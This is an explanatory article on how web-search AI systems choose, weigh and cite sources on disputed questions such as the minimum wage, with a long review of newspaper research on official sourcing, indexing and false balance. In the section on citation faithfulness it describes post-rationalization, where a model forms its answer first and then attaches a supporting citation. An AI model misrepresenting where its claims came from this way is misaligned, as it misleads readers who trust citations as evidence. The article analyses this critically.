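# How AI models with web search choose and weigh sources on disputed questions

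## How a model gets from a question to a cited answer

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can all search the web while answering a question. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then writes its replies piece by piece. Training ends some time before the model is released, and the model has no list of the documents it learned from. Developers therefore add retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds their text to the model's input. The simplest systems search once and then write. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again before it answers.

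Which page a system fetches rarely matters when someone asks for the height of a mountain, but it matters a good deal for a disputed question. A question is disputed when informed people or sources give incompatible answers because they differ over facts, values or both, as they do over whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and a reader who skims the titles can usually tell that the sources disagree. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answer Bubbles* that generative search collapses this list into a single text, so the system determines what information the reader receives, how it is framed and who is credited. This raises the questions of which sources the system used and how much weight it gave each.

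### From the question to the pages

When someone asks "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?", the model normally decides first whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge such as established facts or mathematics. The minimum wage question partly fits both cases. Economists have argued about it for decades, so a model's training data includes much of the debate, but governments keep changing wage floors and researchers keep publishing new studies. Developers can also write standing instructions that make Claude search more or less readily, and ChatGPT users can select Search themselves.

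An ordinary reader sees an answer, with or without links. A developer who calls the model through its programming interface also gets a log that shows whether a search took place. But Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* that when the log shows no page visits, the model may have relied on its training, or the provider may not have disclosed the visits.

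Next the model writes its search queries, a step that *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls its "first editorial decision". The queries need not resemble the question. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, a narrower one about a single drug. In Google's AI search features, the model issues several related queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out.

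On a disputed question, the wording of the query can favour one side before the search runs. "Minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage employment effects review of studies" are both fair ways to search for an answer to the question above, but they would probably bring back different pages. If the memory feature is on, ChatGPT may also use what it has stored about the user to write the query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. A restaurant owner's question about the minimum wage could likewise become a search about restaurants and labour costs, even though the owner didn't ask for that. Developers can usually read the queries in the log.

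The search engine then determines which results the model sees. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a search agent as a model with three possible actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query and returns the top *k* results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The model can influence the ranking only through the wording of its query. If the engine returns ten results, a careful study ranked fortieth won't be among them.

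Outsiders know little about how the engines rank sources. Google uses its core Search ranking systems for AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers in its search product, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet. OpenAI's help page mentions "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information but does not name them. Developers can also filter sources before any ranking takes place. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, explains that they can restrict results to as many as 100 domains or block as many as 100. One sample request in the guide, about a diabetes drug, allows five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. In an application built this way, the developer has decided much of the sourcing in advance, and readers of the answer may have no way of knowing that.

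After searching, the model chooses which pages to open, if any. It can also answer from the snippets alone, a failure that Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. This is risky for questions about the minimum wage, because a snippet may give a study's headline number without saying that it concerns teenagers in one state. Some pages can't be opened or read. Yu and colleagues list dead links, formats that the agent cannot read and sites that block automated visitors. If the journal's site blocks the agent but the press release is accessible, the model reads the press release instead of the paper.

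A model may not receive all the text of a page it opens. OpenAI lets developers set how much web text the model receives. Recent versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write and run a small program that filters the search results before they enter its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Outsiders can follow some of this in OpenAI's log, which records when a reasoning model opens a page or searches within one.

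Finally, the model decides when to stop searching. Anthropic says that a single fact typically takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Yu and colleagues list stopping too early as a characteristic error of search agents. Disputed questions seem especially prone to this error, because the first four pages may all support the same answer and give no sign that a fifth would contradict it.

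### What the model already knew

The model now has two kinds of material, the retrieved text and what it learned in training. The retrieved text has addresses and dates, and a person could in principle read it. Researchers call what the model learned in training parametric memory because it lies in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a topic such as wages in this memory and see who wrote the information.

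What a model learned in training can conflict with what it retrieves. For example, it may have absorbed from older surveys the view that moderate minimum wages eliminate few jobs, and then retrieve a new paper that finds large job losses. Two retrieved papers may also contradict each other. Both cases are called knowledge conflicts. A developer can limit how much web text comes in, but the model settles how much weight to give each passage as it writes, and several things besides the quality of the evidence could affect that weight. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on whichever source came early or stood out, instead of checking sources against each other. The name attached to a claim may also matter, even when the wording is the same, an effect called source preference.

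This is the step that outsiders see least. One way to study it from outside is to run the same questions with and without web search, as Huang and colleagues did with 11,000 real search queries on one model. That comparison shows what search as a whole adds to an answer, but not how much any single page contributed.

### Exposed, selected and cited sources

Much of the confusion about AI sourcing comes from using the word "sources" for three sets of pages. Exposed sources are the pages the search returns, selected sources are the ones the model uses, and cited sources are the ones it names in the answer. In the minimum wage case, a search might return thirty pages, the model use six of them, and the answer link to four.

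Developers use the word "citations" to mean different things. In *Citations*, a guide from xAI, the company behind Grok, it means every address the agent came across, including pages it looked at and judged irrelevant, while "inline citations" are the links in the text. Google, in its search guide for Gemini developers, uses "citations" only for links attached to particular stretches of the answer. An audit that counts "citations" from both would be comparing different things.

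| Developer | What the log shows of the search | What it shows of the citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually the queries; on request, every address that the model consulted | Links to the most relevant pages |
| Anthropic | The queries, and each result's address, title and date; the page text is encrypted | The address, title and up to 150 characters of the cited passage |
| Google | The queries and some suggested searches; no full list of results in the sample response | The address, and the part of the answer that it supports |
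| xAI | Every address that the agent encountered | Links wherever the model places them |

None of the four offers a list of selected sources. Researchers have to infer which sources were selected from the records of the steps before and after selection, and those logs may be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues, who studied models from the spring of 2025, suspected OpenAI in particular of returning only some of the relevant pages a model had visited. They define an attribution gap as the number of relevant pages visited minus the number cited. If a provider leaves uncited pages out of its log, the measured gap will be small no matter what its model read.

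The distinction also has a simple mathematical form. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writing for a company that monitors citations in AI search, splits the chance that a page gets cited into two factors:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

The second factor is the chance that the model cites a page that is available to it. Suppose a search on the minimum wage returns a university working paper 10% of the time, and the model cites the paper in half of those cases. The search returns a lobby group's fact sheet 50% of the time, and the model cites it in a tenth of those cases. Each page is cited in 5% of answers, so a count of citations would rank them equal, even though the model is five times as likely to cite the working paper when it is available and the search engine is five times as likely to return the fact sheet. Laboratory studies that give a model a fixed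 set of documents measure the second factor well but not the first, so they cannot by themselves predict what a live system will cite.

### Why a citation does not prove influence

It is tempting to read a citation as a record of where a sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties that this reading runs together. A citation is correct if the page supports the sentence. It is faithful only if three conditions hold:

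1. The page was among the documents that the model retrieved.
2. The page supports the sentence.
3. The page had a causal effect on the sentence.

Their example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then searched for a document that supported it. The output is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which happened by reading the answer and checking the link.

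The second case is post-rationalization, in which the model writes the answer first and then cites whatever passage looks close enough (Khan and Bhuyan, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026). Khan and Bhuyan add that training might not correct this, because developers now reward some search agents for a correct final answer, whether or not the agent used the passage it cites. Trust in cited answers generally rests on the assumption that the cited document influenced the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this assumption critical and unverified, and post-rationalization is one way it can fail.

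Some systems always post-rationalize their citations. Wallat and colleagues describe designs in which the model writes an answer without citations and a second search then finds pages to support it. These links cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Citations written along with the text may reflect this, but nothing guarantees that they do.

This does little harm in the Berlin example, but in the minimum wage example it changes what the reader can infer. Suppose the answer states that moderate increases eliminate few jobs and correctly cites a paper with that finding. If the model would have written the same sentence after a search that returned only papers showing large job losses, it has merely attached the paper to a view it already held, and the citation misleads readers who take it as evidence of an open-minded look at the literature.

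Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, try to measure "absorption", the degree to which a cited page contributes language, evidence or structure to the answer. Their score combines how often the answer refers to the page, how early, across how many paragraphs, and how much the page's vocabulary and phrasing overlap with the answer's. The score separates a page that fills three paragraphs from one that gets a passing link, but it is a proxy, as they acknowledge. A page that repeats the conventional wisdom will share many words with an answer that the model could have written from memory.

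### Four kinds of dispute

What counts as a good choice of sources depends on what people are disagreeing about.

Some factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, are disputed in public even though experts largely agree on the answer. On these questions, a model serves the reader by finding out where the experts stand, preferably from a review of the whole literature, and saying so. It can mention dissenters, but giving them half the answer would be false balance, because it would make the two sides look more evenly supported than they are.

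The effect of minimum wages on employment is different because economists themselves disagree about how large it is, for which workers, and at what minimum wage, and about which methods can measure it. An answer based on one good study can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. The model needs to draw on sources from across the range of serious findings and to count five pages that all report the same paper as one source. It should also explain why the studies differ, if the sources allow.

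Even if economists agreed that a given rise in the minimum wage would cost some jobs and lift pay for everyone who kept theirs, whether to raise it would still be a question of values. Expertise in labour economics confers no special authority on that question, so counting experts makes little sense. Good sourcing then means finding the main positions as their own defenders put them, including those of the people who would gain or lose, and holding the factual claims in each position to the ordinary standard of evidence.

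Disputed current events may be too recent for any study or the model's training data to cover, as when a restaurant chain closes branches the week after a wage rise and blames the rise. Miyazaki and Thompson tested models on recent events by asking five of them about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 election. The models had to get all current information from pages they found, skimmed and chose. Early coverage is often based on a few statements by the company or officials, and news tends to include roughly the range of views that powerful officials already voice, a pattern called indexing. So the model does best with first-hand documents and reporters who were present, and it should date its claims and say what nobody has confirmed.

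Users do not say what kind of question they are asking, and the two sides of a dispute may disagree about the kind, with one calling the science settled and the other calling it open. The short question about the minimum wage can be several kinds at once. Read literally, it is about an effect that economists dispute, but many people who type it want to know whether to support a rise, and some have just read about the restaurant chain. A model that treats the question as settled will look for one authoritative page and stop there, while one that treats it as a clash of values may quote an advocate from each side without opening a study.

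## Whose voices reach the news: research on officials as sources

Long before search agents existed, reporters had to cover disputed questions with few sources and little time. Since at least the 1970s, sociologists and political scientists have counted the sources reporters use, and have usually found that they rely on officials far more than on anyone else. Heavy reliance on officials and other holders of institutional power is called elite sourcing. If indexing also holds, a disagreement should drop out of the news once powerful officials settle it among themselves, even if the public or outside experts are still arguing.

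### How researchers count sources

Most of the evidence comes from content analysis, which sorts texts into categories by written rules so that someone else could repeat the work and get similar numbers. The researcher decides which outlets and dates to sample, what to count and which categories to use. Coders, often students, then read the material and label it.

How prominent officials appear in a study depends heavily on what the researcher counts. A story might quote a labour minister announcing a higher minimum wage, a restaurant owner complaining about it, and an economist who doubts that many jobs will go. A researcher who counts stories by their main actor would record one story about an official. One who counts speakers would record officials as a third of the sources. One who counts opinions would also have to record whether each favours or opposes the increase, and the economist's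 is hard to classify.

Usually two or more coders label the same material independently, and the researcher reports how well they agree. Chance can inflate raw agreement. If two coders each label 90% of speakers "official" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so researchers often use statistics that correct for chance. Coders can also agree because the rules are easy to follow, even if the rules don't capture what the researcher wants to measure. In *Government's Little Helper*, a study of how American news magazines covered foreign crises, Zaller and Chiu (1999) argue that drilling coders in rigid rules can raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate. They therefore gave their coders one page of instructions and no training.

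In *Deciding What's News*, one of the best-known early counts, the sociologist Herbert Gans (1979) sorted domestic stories by main actor, using CBS television scripts from 1967 and issues of *Newsweek* from 1967, 1971 and 1975. Well-known people took up 71% of the CBS stories and between 72% and 85% of the *Newsweek* columns. Presidents, members of Congress and other federal, state and local officials accounted for 60% of the CBS stories about well-known people. Probably fewer than fifty individuals, most of them high federal officials, appeared repeatedly, while the heads of large corporations rarely appeared unless they were in trouble with the government or the law. Gans avoided presidential election years and left out the Vietnam War. He counted whom the news was about, which is not quite the same as who supplied it.

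In a table by Graber on the sources of front-page stories, government supplied 55% of the sources, people linked to a group 24% and private individuals 4%. Boland (1998) reproduces the table in *Introduction to US Politics*, a course handout. Zaller and Chiu quote Leon Sigal, whose *Reporters and Officials* (1973) is a standard reference on the subject, as concluding that for a reporter, most news is "not what has happened, but what someone says has happened".

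Total counts of sources don't show how early in a story each one appears. *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism?* reports that in BBC news from 2007 and 2012, politicians made up 52.9% of the first eight sources in a story and members of the public 8.2%. The public's share rose to 27.7% among the next eight, but by then the earlier speakers had already framed the issue.

The pattern also depends on the topic. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, an analysis of British newspaper articles, found that of the articles that quoted anyone, 27.4% quoted officials, 24.2% charities, 23.3% parents and 10.2% researchers. These are shares of articles, not of sources, so they can't be compared directly with Graber's figures, but officials were clearly less dominant on this subject.

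### The indexing hypothesis

A news story can rely entirely on officials and still show both sides if those officials disagree. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, Bennett (1990) hypothesized that journalists "index" the voices and viewpoints in both news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate about a topic. On this account, an outside critic gets into the news when someone in power is already voicing a similar opinion.

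Bennett limits the claim to the leading national news organisations, whose standards others copy, and expects small outlets with a political mission or a local audience to depart from it. The relevant range of views is that among prominent officials and blocs likely to affect the outcome, so one isolated extremist in Congress does not widen it. The hypothesis covers voices that the news treats as credible. Protesters also appear, but usually in stories about disobedience or lawbreaking that cast them in a bad light. The hypothesis fits everyday policy and crises better than elections, when the press brings in opinion polls on its own initiative. Bennett expects indexing to work most consistently in military, foreign, trade and macroeconomic policy, and expects more voices on civil liberties and "pocketbook" economics.

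Recent work on climate coverage is at least consistent with the exception for local outlets. *Silenced and privileged voices in media discourses* found that politicians were prominent in all four newspapers it examined, and that the local one included the most activists and grassroots voices. However, the local newspaper was also near the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, which may fully explain the difference.

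Bennett tested the hypothesis on *New York Times* coverage of the contras from January 1983 to October 1986. The contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's revolutionary Sandinista government. President Reagan wanted Congress to fund them, but for three years a majority in the House of Representatives refused most of the requests for military aid. The House agreed in June 1986, and by August Congress had approved $100 million.

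The sample was all 2,148 items listed under Nicaragua in the newspaper's published index. Two coders read the index summaries and recorded whether each item included an opinion on American policy towards the contras, who expressed it, and whether that person or body supported the policy, opposed it or was divided. The categories of speaker were the administration, Congress, the courts, allied governments, the public (including interest groups and polls) and the newspaper's opinion pages. For example, the coders recorded a supportive administration voice when Reagan called the rebels freedom fighters, and a divided congressional voice when a House committee split over funding. Each voice counted equally, whether it came from a president or a poll. The coders' reliability score was .94.

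Of the 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 (68%) came from American government institutions and 139 (about 16%) from Americans outside government, many of them candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. The stories mentioned opinion polls only 30 times, although Harris polls found that opposition to the policy averaged almost 60%.

Bennett then split the coverage into 17 periods and compared how much official opposition the news reported with how far opposition outweighed support on the opinion pages. The correlation was .63, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was .76 with a second measure of opposition on the opinion pages.

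The most telling evidence comes from the spring of 1986, when the White House campaigned against vulnerable members of the House, partly through paid advertising in their districts, and accused opponents of contra aid of being soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19% of the opinions in the news to 5%. Criticism also declined on the opinion pages, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. The few non-governmental voices in the news nearly disappeared, even though a stable majority of the public still opposed contra aid.

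Zaller and Chiu point out that the study took its measure of congressional opinion from the *Times* itself. If the paper had misreported Congress in a way that suited its editorial line, the two would have matched even if neither had followed the other. The study also covers only one issue in one newspaper.

### Forty-two foreign crises

Zaller and Chiu got round the first problem by measuring congressional opinion from the official record. For 35 crises between 1945 and 1991 they used 11 sets of roll-call votes and 22 sets of floor speeches, and in two cases where Congress did nothing they treated its silence as consent. Three coders then rated about 25 paragraphs per crisis from *Time* and *Newsweek* as hawkish (inclining an ordinary reader towards military force), dovish or neutral. The score for a crisis was

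slant = (hawkish − dovish) / (hawkish + dovish + neutral)

so 15 hawkish paragraphs, 5 dovish and 5 neutral give 0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and for reporting they converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the example becomes 0.7. The coders' scores correlated with each other at about .75.

The correlation between congressional opinion and magazine slant was .63, the same as one of Bennett's. Squaring it shows that congressional opinion statistically accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in slant.

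Zaller and Chiu tested two other explanations for the link between politicians' positions and press coverage. If politicians were following the press, they reasoned, the link should be stronger in roll-call votes, which force even cautious members to take a position, than in speeches, which are voluntary. It was slightly stronger in speeches, though the difference was well within chance. The other explanation was that everyone was reacting to the same events in the same way, as most Americans did when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But the link was just as strong in crises with no obvious cue from American culture, such as the one over intervening in Angola. The tests of who led whom are not decisive, as Zaller and Chiu acknowledge, but the results make indexing more plausible.

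Coverage also grew more dovish after military setbacks and in long-running crises, whatever politicians were saying. When Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in 1964, which opened the way to full American involvement in Vietnam, the House vote was unanimous and the magazines' slant was .88. During the Tet offensive of 1968, only 16% of the congressional speeches were hawkish and the slant had fallen to .31. In Zaller and Chiu's statistical model, the change in Congress explains about two-fifths of the predicted fall, and the circumstances of the war explain the rest.

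The amount of coverage an event gets may also depend on whether officials speak about it. In March 1945 *Time* covered the Soviet transfer of the German province of Silesia to Poland in a single sentence, under the headline "Major Development". No member of Congress had made a speech about the Soviet takeover.

### Where the pattern weakens

When Zaller and Chiu added seven crises from the 1990s, the link between opinion in Congress and the slant of news coverage nearly vanished. In the earlier cases, a swing in Congress from wholly dovish to wholly hawkish went with a rise of .73 in slant, as rated by the one coder who worked on both sets. In the new cases the rise was .14. Across both sets, it was .79 for crises with a communist adversary and .17 for the rest. Before the American intervention in Haiti in 1994, 81% of congressional speeches opposed military action, yet both magazines leaned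 in favour of it. On Somalia in 1992, the magazines drew on aid workers and foreign diplomats, whose doubts about the mission proved well founded.

This led Zaller and Chiu to distinguish three kinds of indexing. In source indexing, reporters summarise whoever they happen to talk to. In power indexing, they favour people who can affect what happens next. In political indexing, they report the story that political authorities want, out of fear or uncertainty. Zaller and Chiu suspect that political indexing drove the Cold War results and that a mixture of the other two has since replaced it. That is a guess from a few examples, but it would explain why the correlation with Congress fell while reporters went on depending on sources.

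Althaus (2003), in *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead*, found even more independence in evening television news during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Sources outside the American government produced far more criticism of US involvement than domestic political leaders did. The amount of critical coverage also tended not to rise and fall with official criticism, contrary to what indexing predicts.

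In *The Media and the Gulf War*, Allen and colleagues (1994) were more critical of the news coverage of the same crisis. They note that hours before the bombing began, a plurality of Americans would have accepted a settlement that gave Iraq part of Kuwait, if Kuwait agreed, yet the news conveyed a growing consensus. Both studies could be right, because television news can include plenty of criticism from outside government without that criticism looking like the opinion of ordinary Americans.

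Hooghe and Stolle compared television news in nine countries in the week before the 2003 Iraq war, and their results also went against expectations. *The 2003 Iraqi war in the media* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2005) reports that coverage in Britain, whose government backed the war, looked much like coverage in Germany and Belgium, whose governments opposed it. American stations were the clearest exception. The study covered one week and few items per country, so it is thin evidence either way, but it suggests caution about applying a theory built on American news to other countries.

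### Why officials dominate

Bennett compares three explanations. The first is that officials' dominance of the news serves the owners of media companies, because a narrow political debate protects their business climate. Routine professional decisions about whom to cover with limited staff are enough to produce this dominance without censorship. The second is that officials and reporters need each other, since officials want publicity and reporters have to fill the day's news. The third is democratic deference, the idea that the press acts responsibly when it favours officials' views because officials represent the voters. People who hold this position often want more official voices in the news, as a check on liberal reporters.

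The case for mutual need is the most detailed, because Gans watched journalists at work. A network put its evening programme together between 9 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., and an official who speaks for a whole agency saves the reporter from interviewing everyone else in it. Editors can also defend a controversial story more easily if its source is someone in authority. Reporters assigned to one agency depend on its staff for information, so they sometimes hold back stories that would anger the staff. Officials also produce a great deal of material. According to figures in Boland's handout, the US Air Force alone reported 45,000 news releases from its headquarters and units in 1979–80, and another 615,000 for hometown news.

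Deadlines and access explain why a reporter calls the Pentagon first. They explain less well why critics disappear from the news when officials agree, since reporters can still call those critics. Bennett argues that indexing works as a shared rule of thumb about what counts as news. It keeps owners' risks low, gives reporters a quick guide, and lets everyone involved describe it as respect for democracy. Liberal reporters can follow it too, and air liberal criticism whenever liberals in government voice it. But all three explanations predict many official voices, and counting voices can't reveal anyone's motives. Bennett doubts that interviews would help much, because journalists asked about their habits tend to offer formal justifications.

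### When other voices should come forward

Bennett proposes that journalists may reasonably give officials a privileged voice unless official debate excludes or marginalises a stable majority of the public, or there is reason to doubt that officials are acting properly. In those cases, he thinks journalists should give prominence to polls, opposition groups, academics and analysts.

One could defend deference to officials by asking who gave journalists the job of correcting Congress. Bennett heard versions of this argument from journalists. An ABC News executive justified a slanted analysis of Central America by saying it accurately described the government's own analysis. When Bennett pressed the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw on why El Salvador had dropped out of the news, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. The argument has some merit. Early polls showed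 that many Americans didn't know which side their government was backing in Nicaragua, and a reader who wants to know what the United States will do next learns more from a committee chair than from a professor.

But the argument depends on voters punishing officials who get things wrong, which they can hardly do if the news never shows them an alternative. The point about public ignorance also fits poorly with the evidence. Half of the *Times*'s references to polls on the contras came in the first year, when the public was most confused, and the newspaper paid less attention to public opinion as people learned more.

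Deference to officials is harder to defend in the case of the Gulf of Tonkin, because the officials had the facts wrong. *Time* and *Newsweek* printed vivid accounts of a second attack on American ships, but later official information showed that it never took place. Zaller and Chiu cite many accounts that State Department and Pentagon officials were divided over escalation, yet neither magazine analysed where retaliation might lead. So readers did not get the real range of even official opinion. *When the Press Fails* makes a similar complaint about coverage of the Bush administration, whose credible challengers often ended up in small items on the back pages.

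Deference to officials seems legitimate on policy choices but not on factual questions. An elected government is entitled to set the minimum wage, and reporters should explain what it has decided and why, but winning an election doesn't make ministers authorities on how many jobs the decision will eliminate. Bennett's norm also has a gap here, because it calls for outside voices only when official debate excludes majority opinion or when officials' conduct is suspect. Neither condition applies if officials and the public share a factual mistake and specialists know better. For factual disputes, the norm should also call for outside voices when officials' claims conflict with good outside evidence.

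### From newsrooms to search agents

Several of the causes that Gans documented do not apply to a model that searches the web, because it has no evening broadcast to fill and does not need to keep any official's goodwill. Others have rough counterparts. A model can search and read only so much, and some sites block it. Search ranking determines which pages it sees first, much as a press office or a reporter's contacts determine who is easy to reach. Training may also lead it to give officials more weight, because decades of news stories treat them as authorities. In some experiments, models rank government sources above newspapers, and deployed systems sometimes cite councils over local papers.

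A model's account of a dispute can also be skewed even if the model has no bias toward particular sources. Many of the pages a search returns are news stories, and the reporters who wrote them have already chosen whom to quote. Suppose that the main parties have fought for years over the minimum wage and then agree to freeze it. Economists are as divided as before, but reporters have less reason to call them. A search agent could open ten articles from ten outlets, weigh them fairly and still make the debate look settled.

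The prediction is that any system that chooses sources will present a narrower range of views when powerful officials agree, whatever the public or outside experts think. Researchers could test this by finding issues on which officials came to agree while expert and public opinion did not change, and comparing the system's answers from before and after that agreement.

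## False balance: what equal treatment does to unequal evidence

If reporters follow officials, dissent can disappear from the news while experts are still arguing. Reporters' habit of looking for two sides can distort coverage the other way, by making a handful of dissenters look like half the field. Media researchers call this false balance. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper, describes it as improperly presenting opposing viewpoints as though they had a comparable claim to be believed.

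Equal treatment is sometimes right. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, took several examples from a standing panel of economists at leading American universities. When the panel considered whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. An article that quotes one economist from each side describes that split fairly well, though it leaves out the 27% who were uncertain. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed, so an article in the same format would badly mislead its readers. Nobody can detect false balance from the text alone, because it depends on how the text compares with a reference distribution, such as the actual spread of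 qualified opinion.

Reporters quote both sides partly because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the training to work out which scientist is right. For this reason, the media scholars Dunwoody and Peters called balance a "surrogate for validity checks".

### Global warming in the American press

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They found 3,543 stories about global warming in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. They left out editorials, letters and book reviews, and took about every sixth story, which gave them 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

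| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides, but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides, but emphasised doubt | 6.2% |

The benchmark came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Boykoff and Boykoff considered the second category the closest match to the science, so they did not expect newspapers to leave out the doubters. They objected to the third category. In a 1995 example, the *Washington Post* reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country at risk from rising seas, and then quoted a London weather forecaster who saw "no evidence for global warming".

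In 1988 and 1989, the great majority of stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories took over in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, and their share differed significantly from the scientific benchmark in every year to 2002. Coverage became more evenly divided just as scientists were setting out their agreement. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. They also cite Wilkins's earlier finding that government officials overtook scientists as the most cited source in 1989 and 1990. Many of those officials relied on the sceptics' work. Elite sourcing and false balance can therefore reinforce each other, because reporters treat a fringe view as a "side" once someone in power adopts it.

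Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories that discussed what to do about warming. They classed 78.2% as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this balance as bias too, arguing that scientists had agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary.

A writer at the blog Inkstain objected in 2008 that this conflates what the science says with what people should do about it. The writer noted that Maxwell Boykoff had by then drawn the same distinction himself. Boykoff criticised a debate moderator for asking presidential candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity", because scientists agree about the cause, but the seriousness of the threat is a judgement that people can reasonably debate.

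The objection holds for the second measure, so the 78.2% is not good evidence of false balance, but the 52.6% from the first measure still is. Boykoff and Boykoff could cite a 1990 declaration in which hundreds of scientists urged governments to act at once, but this shows only that those scientists shared a recommendation. Climate science can estimate how much warming a voluntary scheme would prevent, but whether to compel companies to cut emissions also depends on how much people will pay and who should pay.

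### How far the pattern faded

Other researchers kept citing the 2004 paper, often as evidence of a current problem. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, counted 808 citations since 2016 and checked whether the problem still existed. They coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that took a view on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (5.6%) treated human and natural causes as equal, and 113 (4.2%) played down or denied the human role. The trend line for accurate coverage rose from about 87% to 92% over the period.

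The two studies are not strictly comparable. The later one included letters and opinion pieces, and its "accurate" category included stories that only assumed human-caused warming. One of its examples reports a senator's plan for an emissions bill without discussing causes. As such stories became more common, measured accuracy would rise even if reporters handled disputes as before. But among the newspapers in both studies, the falsely balanced share fell to 6.9% at the *New York Times* and 3.9% at the *Washington Post*. A change in coding rules is unlikely to explain a fall of that size from a majority.

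Some newspapers were much less accurate than average. In Canada's *National Post*, 71% of articles were accurate, the same share as in Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and its Sunday edition. The figure was 73% in Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* and 97% in the *Toronto Star*. At the *National Post*, articles that rejected the consensus outnumbered falsely balanced ones by about two to one, so a rule against false balance would not address most of its inaccurate articles.

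McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to stop making blanket statements about "balanced" climate coverage. They add that the public argument has moved from denying the science to undermining particular policies, where accurate coverage is much harder to define.

False balance can still return with a new subject. In September 2025 President Trump warned of a link between autism and paracetamol taken in pregnancy. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, news reports presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. This is a reviewer's interpretation of the coverage, which is weaker evidence than a count of articles. But the mechanism resembles the one from 1990, with an official supplying the second side.

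### What two opposing quotes do to readers

Content analysis can show that an article is lopsided, but not that it misleads readers. A sensible reader might see two experts disagree, learn that nearly all their colleagues side with one of them, and discount the other. Koehler tested whether readers do this, under conditions that made it easier. All participants saw an exact count of expert opinion, and some also read two opposing comments.

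In the first three experiments, participants estimated the overall score that a review website had given to ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that had divided them. A table showed how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. The balance group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them that he had picked the excerpts this way. The excerpts added almost no information to the table, yet people who read them distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, in experiments with 184, 275 and 281 participants. The shift in points was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for a good film fell from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read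 it.

The fourth experiment used the economists. Each of 393 people saw one statement and the percentage of the panel that agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. Two of the four statements had strong agreement behind them and two did not. The balance group also read a comment from one economist on each side. Koehler then asked how much the experts agreed, how likely two experts picked at random were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further experts would agree with the statement. The second question has an answer that anyone could work out from the table:

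- Carbon tax: 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87
- Minimum wage: 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36² ≈ 0.35

The comments narrowed the gap people perceived between the high-agreement and low-agreement issues. Nearly all of the change came from the high-agreement issues, where people now saw less agreement than there was. The effect accounted for about 3% of the variation in their combined answers (a partial eta squared of .028) and was clear on the first two questions but not the third. On the high-agreement issues, people who had read the comments were also less inclined to say the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

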